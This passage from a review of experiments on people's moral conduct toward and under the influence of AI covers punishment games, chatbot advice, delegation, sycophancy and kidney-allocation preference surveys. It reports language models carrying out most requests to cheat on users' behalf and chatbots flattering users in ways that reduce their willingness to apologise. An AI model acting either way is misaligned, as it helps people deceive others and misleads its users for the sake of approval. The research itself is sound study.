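None of these participants was choosing a rule for a machine. A person who freezes in front of two cages may still think, on reflection, that a car should minimise harm. People's considered answers may be better evidence of what they want cars to do than their conduct under pressure. The experiments matter more for claims about what people will buy, use or tolerate.

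### Paying to punish a machine

Ratings of blame and outrage cost nothing to give, so economists study anger with games in which players must give up money to punish someone. The simplest is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In a version run at University College Dublin, the first player, a person or an AI, proposed to keep $0.90 of a dollar and give $0.10. Rejecting this offer cost the second player $0.10 and the first player $0.90.

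*We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could give up their own money to punish unfair humans or machines. They retaliated against the machines just as often as against the humans. A player who cared only about money would never do either, and punishing a machine doesn't seem to make sense, because it cannot feel the loss.

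Not every game gives this result. BlueSky Education's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds* reports that participants in the Dublin experiment were significantly more likely to accept the ten cents when they believed an AI had made the offer, so they punished the AI less. The researchers suspect that people adjust their behaviour to a partner they consider logical and expect less fairness from it.

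Zhang (2024) reports a result in the same direction in a poster. Participants first had to accept another player's unfair split. In a second game, they could sacrifice some of their own reward to punish an unfair player and reward a fair one. Of 499 people, 18.73% made this sacrifice after unfair treatment by a human and 11.69% after unfair treatment by an AI, apparently because they blamed the AI less. Since this choice also rewarded a third party, it measures generosity as well as revenge.

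The much larger experiments, with 6,000 people, show that people will pay to punish machines. Whether they punish machines as readily as humans probably depends on the game. It may matter whether punishment is a separate act or a side effect of refusing money, and who players think bears the machine's losses.

People may also punish machines and humans equally without feeling equally satisfied. The experiments that Dolan described are probably those in Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026), which measured how far punishment left people feeling that justice had been done. In the first main study, people felt less satisfied after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Two further studies replicated only some of the findings, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice.

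The researchers tested two explanations for why punishing a machine leaves people unsatisfied. One is that people punish to send the wrongdoer a message, which a machine may seem unable to understand. The other is that people punish to make the wrongdoer suffer, and a machine may seem unable to suffer. They also examined whether frustrated punishers would turn on innocent people nearby, which would make the lack of satisfaction a practical problem.

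People may also punish a bot because other people are watching. In *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives*, Dolan (2023) reported experiments in which people's treatment of bots affected trust within mixed groups of people and machines. If how a player treats a machine affects that player's reputation, punishing an unfair bot could be worth the money even if the punisher gets no satisfaction from it.

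The question matters for law because a court or regulator could penalise an AI system itself, for example by ordering its deletion. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the legal response to harm by AI falls short of what the public expects. The experiments suggest that people might demand such a penalty and still feel that nobody had been punished for the harm.

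### Cooperation and generosity

People will pay to punish an unfair machine but are reluctant to reward a fair one. In the trust game described at the start, players returned a human's favour far more often than a machine's. Some researchers call this shortfall the "machine penalty".

Part of it may come from unclear instructions about the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that experiments differ drastically in how researchers handle those earnings and what they tell participants about them.

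This cannot be the whole explanation, because people also cooperate less when an AI is acting for a human. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, described research in which an AI made decisions on a person's behalf. The person's partners showed less trust, fairness and cooperation, and everyone ended up worse off. When partners were unsure whether an AI was deciding, they behaved normally.

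Uncertainty about whether a partner is a human or a machine therefore closes the gap in cooperation, but a company that relied on it would have to hide from customers which one they were dealing with. Incentives are a more honest remedy. In another experiment, both rewards and punishments increased cooperation with partners that players believed were machines, and combining the two eliminated the gap. The researchers had not predicted that the combination would work so well, so this result needs to be tested again.

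People can also be generous to machines. In a study described in TechCentral.ie's *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay*, 189 office workers brainstormed with AI assistants in virtual reality. After each task, they split as much as four Swiss francs between themselves and the assistant. Johan, an assistant with a male body and voice, received 2.96 francs on average. Johanna, which ran on the same language model but had a female body and voice, received 2.54. Both averages are more than half the maximum, perhaps because the researchers described the money as funding the AI's development.

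Participants' conduct in the experiment also differed from their stated principles. Of 34 participants interviewed afterwards, 30 said that an assistant's gender would make no difference to how much they trusted or rewarded it, yet Johanna earned 14% less than Johan. The 14% is an average over the whole group, so these 30 people may not have been the ones who paid her less. Participants also rated Johanna as less human-like, and because there was only one avatar of each gender, the researchers could not tell whether that or her gender lowered her pay.

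### What taxi rides reveal

A person who takes a driverless taxi spends real money and accepts a real risk. But rising ridership does not by itself refute surveys in which people say that such cars frighten them. Ridership figures count trips rather than people, so they can rise even while the number of people who report being frightened also rises.

In a hypothetical city of a million adults, 600,000 say they are afraid of driverless cars. If 20,000 of the others take five rides a week, a company running the cars can announce 100,000 weekly rides. It could double that figure by attracting another 20,000 people who were never afraid, even if fear in the rest of the city stayed the same or increased. To learn whether people overcome their fear, researchers would have to ask the same individuals about it before and after they had the chance to ride.

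Even a frightened person may ride if the fare is low enough. Suppose a driverless trip costs $12 and the same trip with a human driver costs $18. Someone who takes the cheaper car has shown only that:

dislike of the driverless car < $6

where the dislike is the extra amount they would pay for a human driver, all else being equal. They may still think the car should not be on the road. A company could learn more by offering randomly chosen customers different discounts and recording how many switch at each price. That would measure how much riders dislike the car, though not whether they think the company runs it responsibly.

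The calculation also assumes that the passenger has another way to travel. Someone who cannot drive and has missed the last bus may have to choose between a driverless taxi and a long walk. Habit weakens the evidence further. A regular customer may think hard about safety before the first ride but no longer consider it by the fiftieth, so 50 rides should not be counted as 50 separate endorsements. People who never ride do not necessarily object to driverless taxis, since the service may not reach their street or they may own a car.

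Taxi rides are even weaker evidence about the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described. Their participants chose between cars with different rules about whom to protect. A taxi passenger buys a trip, and the company sets the rules for the whole fleet. Ridership could show a preference between rules only if passengers knew which rules each car followed and could choose between cars with different ones.

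Pedestrians and cyclists share the risk but are not counted in the passenger figures. The girl whom a Waymo hit in Santa Monica had not ordered a taxi, and the car had no passengers. People outside the car can show what they want only in other ways, such as complaining, voting, or asking for the cars to be kept away when children arrive at and leave school, as school districts in Atlanta and Austin did. These are also choices, and some of them take time and effort, but they are easiest for the most organised groups. A fair measure of public approval would have to include people who neither ride in the cars nor write to the council.

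## Experiments on how machine advice and delegation change conduct

A machine can change how people treat one another by advising them or carrying out their instructions. Ratings, punishments and taxi fares show what people think of a machine, which is a poor guide to this influence. People may enjoy a chatbot that makes them less willing to apologise to a friend, or sincerely deny that its advice affected them when it did. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to different advice, or to different ways of instructing a machine, and compare what the groups then do.

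### Contradictory advice about a trolley

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. A week later, the researchers showed each participant one of six answers and asked them to judge either diverting the trolley or pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

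The advice changed people's judgements in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view, including among people who knew that a chatbot had written it. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT made no clear difference, although it may have slightly reduced the advice's effect in the bridge dilemma.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have given similar accounts of what they would have thought without it, but their accounts differed in the direction of the advice each group had read. Many participants had evidently adopted the chatbot's position and believed it was their own.

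Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it left them with the more attentive readers, so the effect may be smaller among people who skim. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether one kind of advice influenced people more than the other.

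Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, and it also affected some non-moral decisions. It did not affect every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

### Advice to cheat for money

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether advice changes what people do when they can earn money by lying. Unlike people judging a trolley dilemma, its participants had money at stake. They rolled a die in private and reported the number, knowing that one in ten of them would be paid, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports average 3.5 in a large group, so a higher average means that some people lied.

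The team first paid 367 people to write advice, with a possible bonus for persuading readers either to report honestly or to report a six. They then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on these texts to produce similar advice. Another 1,817 people read one piece of advice, or none, before reporting their roll. The table gives the average reports of people who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

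| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Cheat | 4.59 | 4.58 |

The average without advice was 3.98, about 0.5 above an honest average, so some people lied without encouragement. Advice to cheat raised this excess to about 1.1, while advice to be honest had no reliable effect. Leib and colleagues suggest that people use advice as an excuse. Consistent with this, participants who read advice to cheat rated lying as more common and easier to justify than those who read advice to be honest. Advice to be honest offers no such excuse to someone already tempted to lie.

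Most liars apparently reported a number below six. After the AI advised them to cheat, 32% of participants reported a six, compared with the 17% expected from honest rolls. If every liar had claimed a six, a 32% share of sixes would have put the average report at only about 4.0.

Other participants knew who had written their advice. Those who knew that an algorithm had advised them to cheat reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as those who did not know. Participants who had to guess the source were right only half the time, so disclosure gave people new information, but it didn't change their behaviour. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, but the researchers kept the comparison fair by screening out incoherent texts from both sources.

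### Conforming to a machine's moral answers

In classic conformity experiments, people give an answer they would not have given alone because everyone else in the room has given it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, tested whether a machine can have the same effect on moral decisions. The study divided 165 people into four groups of about 41, and each person answered 18 moral dilemmas.

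A control group answered without outside influence. In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, though an assistant was playing recordings in a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. For 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral norms.

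Venerina and colleagues scored conformity on an index and read lower numbers as more conformity. The average was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. Adding reasons made a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The index does not show what share of people changed their answers, and the researchers describe it confusingly. They measured distance from reference answers that they say they derived from the control group. If that description is literally correct, a low score means that a participant resisted the pressure, so the conclusion depends on whether the researchers scored the answers as they intended.

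They also conclude that an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as a human majority did. The two groups did not differ reliably, but they were too small to show that the effects were equal. The true difference could plausibly be around 0.3 points, as large as the measured effect of adding reasons. The comparison was also uneven, because the actors gave no reasons. Adding a group that heard people argue for their answers would help separate the influence of the arguments from that of the machine.

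The quality of the justification probably matters too. In an experiment by Landes and others, people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with a bad justification (cited in Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*).

Participants in the conformity experiment also wrote their answers on a private form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. People seem to have agreed with the actors aloud to avoid standing out, while those who agreed with the AI that gave reasons may have been persuaded. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's influence may last longer, but participants filled in the form during the same session, so the experiment didn't test this.

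### Delegating a dishonest task

People who would not lie themselves may still let a machine lie for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a version of the die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. The researchers knew the real rolls, so they could tell which participants had cheated. They randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

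| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules for the program had to state the cheating explicitly, for example by telling it to report a six after a three. Those who trained the program chose among three sets of examples, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always six. Those given a dial could turn it towards "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can have a machine misreport without telling it exactly how. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

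The options themselves may account for some of the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would be honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed rate. The slightest turn towards profit counted as partial cheating. A quarter of the rule-writers cheated, more than the researchers had expected, and this is harder to explain away because they had to state the false reports explicitly.

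In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent in ordinary language, which is how most people now instruct AI systems. Participants classed about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and this share did not differ reliably between the two kinds of agent. In a similar experiment on tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they told humans to declare (85.0%).

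Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models, including GPT-4, carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-rolling task and 60% in the tax task. Delegating to machines could therefore increase cheating even if people asked for it no more often.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance, but in the die-rolling task only an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked well on all four. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was enough for GPT-4 but not for the three newer models. All four are now old, so current systems may comply more or less often. The experiments with the dial and the rules used simple programs, so their findings do not depend on any language model.

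After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues suggest making that the default. They also mention real cases that resemble their experiments, such as a rent-setting algorithm involved in unlawful price fixing. These cases show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not how the landlords would have behaved without the software.

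Delegation can also improve conduct. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Perhaps it helps to commit to a plan before seeing what the others do. The effect of delegation seems to depend on whether the instruction lets people hide a selfish choice or commits them to a cooperative one. The same paper cites an experiment by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, so people may also be less honest when the other party is a machine.

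### Flattering chatbots and apologies

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

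In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then tested how such endorsement affects users. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The table compares the flattering reply with the critical one.

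| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. In these conflicts, a 10% reduction was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. 75% of those who had received a critical reply from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Warm, human-like wording made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

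Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. They were also about 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. A company that chose between two chatbots by user ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise. (Whether user approval is a suitable target for design is a separate question.)

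The second experiment most clearly separated participants' trust in a reply from its influence on them. Participants read the same AI-written replies, but some believed a person had written them. They trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement about as much as when they thought a person had written it.

None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. According to the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, the critical chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap in willingness to repair could therefore come from flattery, criticism or both. It also isn't clear that more apologies are always better. Reddit users had judged the people who posted the imagined conflicts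 to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the participants who discussed real conflicts, and some of them may have had little to apologise for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but it suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot.

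### Trials that lasted longer than one conversation

All these experiments measured people's responses in the same session. In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems where approval could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

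Users of the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, but became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

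People also report acting on chatbots' advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies. The difference between the groups was 16 points, and nobody checked what participants had actually done. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the chat about hobbies.

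Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They found that several changes in how people saw the chatbot, such as feeling closer to it, came mainly from repeated use and not from the chatbot's access to personal details. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial can't show how people's answers would have changed over five days without one.

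In the study closest to a field experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Most participants had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to an AI. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

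This is good evidence that everyday use of AI can affect people's social lives, but it doesn't show whether the participants became kinder or more honest. Another weakness is that the follow-up reached 76% of the two-week group but only 66% of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed in how lonely they were.

Longer studies lose even more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but such corrections rest on assumptions about who leaves. The participants had also chosen to use the service themselves, so if heavy users were doing worse after a year, loneliness could have led to heavy use as easily as heavy use led to loneliness.

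### What would show a lasting effect on conduct

An effect can persist simply because its cause does. Two weeks after the ban, people in Zhao and colleagues' two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others, so their lower loneliness may reflect current habits and not a lasting change. To tell these apart, researchers would give people different chatbots for several months, then give everyone the same one and measure again later:

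lasting effect = (average conduct of the flattered group) − (average conduct of the neutral group), once both have used the same chatbot for some time

A group with no chatbot would show whether even the neutral chatbot had changed people. Deliberately flattering users for months might harm them, but a company that already planned to make its chatbot less flattering could make the change for a random half of its users first.

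The trial would also have to measure conduct. Cheng and colleagues asked people how willing they were to make amends, but people often don't act on their intentions. With everyone's consent, researchers could ask the other person in the conflict whether they received an apology. To study delegation, an employer could randomly assign staff to expense software that takes either exact rules or a general goal, then audit both groups' claims. If staff who had used the general goal still padded their claims after going back to filling in the forms themselves, the software would have changed more than how they gave instructions.

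## Repeated surveys of who should receive a kidney

A chatbot can change people's moral judgements in one conversation, but judgements also change when nobody is trying to influence them. This is a problem for designers who want a machine to apply people's own priorities, because they usually survey each person once, fit a preference model to the answers and use it to decide new cases. In much of the research on whether this works, participants choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

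### From choices to priority scores

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 online workers which features of patients a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Eighty named age, which the instructions had given as an example. The next most common answers were behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use (53), and general health (44). Only 18 mentioned dependents.

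The team combined the three most popular features into eight types of patient. Another 289 online workers then chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
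| Aged 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

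chance of choosing A over B = (score of A) / (score of A + score of B)

For the top two patients this gives 1 / 1.236, or about 81%.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties in kidney exchange, where different sets of swaps can allow the same number of transplants. Among the sets with the most transplants, their algorithm picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The survey had no questions about whether to save two patients of one type or three of another, so the team thought it wrong to use the scores to decide such cases. In the table, the scores of the lower seven types add up to only 0.48, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would treat one patient of the top type rather than seven patients, one of each lower type.

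In simulations of five years of exchanges, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the tie-breaking. With it, the top-ranked type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Almost all of this difference was among patient-donor pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Evenly spaced scores, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the patients in the same order gave nearly the same results. For breaking ties, then, the order of the patients matters much more than the size of the gaps between their scores.

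Freedman and colleagues describe the project as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, where doctors, patients and donors would need a say. Other researchers have since applied preference models to heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026).

### Why a 90% preference does not mean nine times the value

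If people choose patient A over patient B 90% of the time, the formula gives A nine times B's score, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. But this ratio measures how reliably people choose A, not how much more important they think it is to treat A. Almost everyone may choose A even if they think A's advantage is very small.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) report a survey question about two patients who were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, which would give that patient a far higher score. When they could toss a coin instead, most preferred to, so they evidently did not think that one fewer drink a week made a patient's life many times more worth saving.

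### Fitting a model to one person's choices

The usual weighted-sum model for pairwise comparisons can also describe one person's choices. It is easiest to use in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

ln(chance of A / chance of B) = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Each feature's weight *w* multiplies the difference between the two patients on that feature. A computer searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

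Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has two more dependents. The log-odds of choosing A are 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the person is equally likely to choose either patient. If A would instead gain 15 more years than B, the log-odds rise to 0.5 and the chance of choosing A rises to 62%.

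A second person has weights of 0.2 and 1.0. This person also treats a dependent as equal to five years of life, but would choose A in the 15-year case 73% of the time, because larger weights make choices more consistent. The model therefore allows for some inconsistency in choices, but it assumes that the weights stay the same.

### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but based their results on the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

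The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their own most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten would score 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because one of the two options must account for at least half the answers.

When nearly everyone agreed on which patient in a pair should receive the kidney, each person also gave the same answer about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, people gave something other than their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time on average. In one such case, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years and had no dependents. The first patient had also waited longer, but would be able to work fewer hours than the second. Participants split 53% to 47%, and individuals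 gave their usual answer 86% of the time. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the larger study's controversial cases, people took longer on average over answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds) than over answers that matched it (9 to 10 seconds). Their answers were less stable when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, so many of the changes probably occurred where people found the two patients hard to separate.

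Close calls are also the cases a designer most needs. If a patient with no dependents would gain 40 more years of life than a patient with one dependent, almost any plausible set of weights predicts the same choice. Only a nearly balanced pair can show whether a person treats a dependent as equal to five years or seven, and people's answers are least consistent for these pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched for about 80% of pairs when two models came from the same person's sessions, and for 73 to 75% when they came from different people. When the researchers simulated a person who always followed one fixed rule, the predictions from that person's sessions matched for about 88% of pairs.

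People agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers based each model on one session's answers when comparing a person with themselves, but on all of a participant's answers when comparing different people. Models based on fewer answers contain more error, so the figure of 80% probably understates how much people agree with themselves.

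### A larger survey and its prediction errors

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar survey with up to five sessions and eight features for each patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They saw each of six repeated pairs of patients twice per session, and departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The people who stayed and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than the rest, so the general public's answers may be less stable.

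A 20% rate of change is worse than it sounds. If a person saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time, their most common answer would, by luck, make up 66% of the total on average, giving a 34% rate of change. The least stable averages are therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

The team's measure of model stability corrects for chance agreement. They fitted a model to each session and had every two models of the same person judge 10,000 random pairs:

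model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

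Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. They compared 153 participants who were relatively unstable on both measures with 147 who were relatively stable on both. When each participant had their own model, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points with a single language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model made more errors for every group.

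Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, even the best possible prediction will be wrong 20% of the time. But random inconsistency would cause as many errors one day after training as eight days after. For the unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, which suggests that some people's priorities changed.

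### When a changed answer is reflection and when it is noise

Response stability can't distinguish a change of mind from wavering. Suppose one person chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five, while another alternates between them. Both score 50%, although the first person may have reached a new view and the second may not have a view at all.

What a designer should do depends on why the answers changed:

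| Reason for the change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The person thought about it and changed their view | Give later answers more weight |
| The person was tired or distracted | Average over sessions, or leave out the careless answers |
| The person finds the two patients about equal | Record a tie |
| The person has not yet formed a view | Keep asking before fitting a model |

In Keswani and colleagues' survey, the people with the most stable answers relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case designers should trust their later answers. Or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features 60 times a session and started taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. The researchers conclude that designers cannot tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone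 and need to ask them for their reasons.

In an experiment, researchers could randomly assign some people to judge ten pairs per session and others to judge 60. If only the second group came to rely on a single feature, fatigue would be the likely cause. Researchers could also show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. A designer who uses only that answer is following people's considered preferences instead of their actual ones, and that choice needs its own justification.

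Boerstler and colleagues suggest that a single survey is enough when people's preferences are likely to be clear or when 80 to 90% stability is acceptable. But they think researchers should repeat the difficult questions when the decision is as serious as who gets a kidney.

### What it means to toss a coin

Some answers may be unstable because people did not want to choose. McElfresh and colleagues asked 122 people the same 15 questions about pairs of patients. Sixty of them had to choose a patient, while the other 62 could toss a coin instead and did so for 30% of their answers.

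Researchers often assume that people who toss a coin see the patients as equal. If so, splitting the coin tosses evenly between the two patients should give the same result as making everyone choose. Another option is to ignore the coin tosses. The table shows each method's result for the patient who received more votes.

| Method | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 83% |
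| Coin tosses ignored | 89% |
| Coin tosses split evenly | 77% |

Neither method reproduces the forced choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have chosen a coin toss must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Many people therefore seem to lean towards one patient without thinking the difference is large enough to decide who gets the kidney. A survey with only two options records that slight leaning as a full preference.

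People may also toss a coin because both patients have a strong claim, because neither does, or because each is better in some respects. Others may not want to be responsible for the decision. McElfresh and colleagues turned several of these reasons into formulas. In the simplest, a person tends to toss a coin when the difference between the patients' scores is below a personal threshold. They tested the formulas on 106 people who had used the coin at least once in a larger survey. The simple threshold gave the best predictions for 27% of them, and a formula in which people toss a coin when both patients have a strong claim was best for 21%.

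The reason affects what a machine should do. Someone who sees two patients as equal might be content for a machine to pick one at random, but someone who doesn't want to be responsible for the choice might prefer a doctor or a committee to decide.

### What pairwise choices miss

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney and had them explain their choices between three pairs of patients. Half used a feature in a way that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum gives each dependent the same weight, so it would overstate the importance of the second or understate that of the first. Others considered waiting time only when it approached five years, because they had learned that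 patients on dialysis live about five to ten years on average.

The importance of one feature can also depend on another. Two people thought that dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. Several ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list, and decided by the remaining differences. A designer can build such rules into a model. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses Boerstler and colleagues' data and simulated people who follow rules such as "tallying", or choosing the patient who is better on more features. But the designer has to know which rules to include, and these rules differ from person to person.

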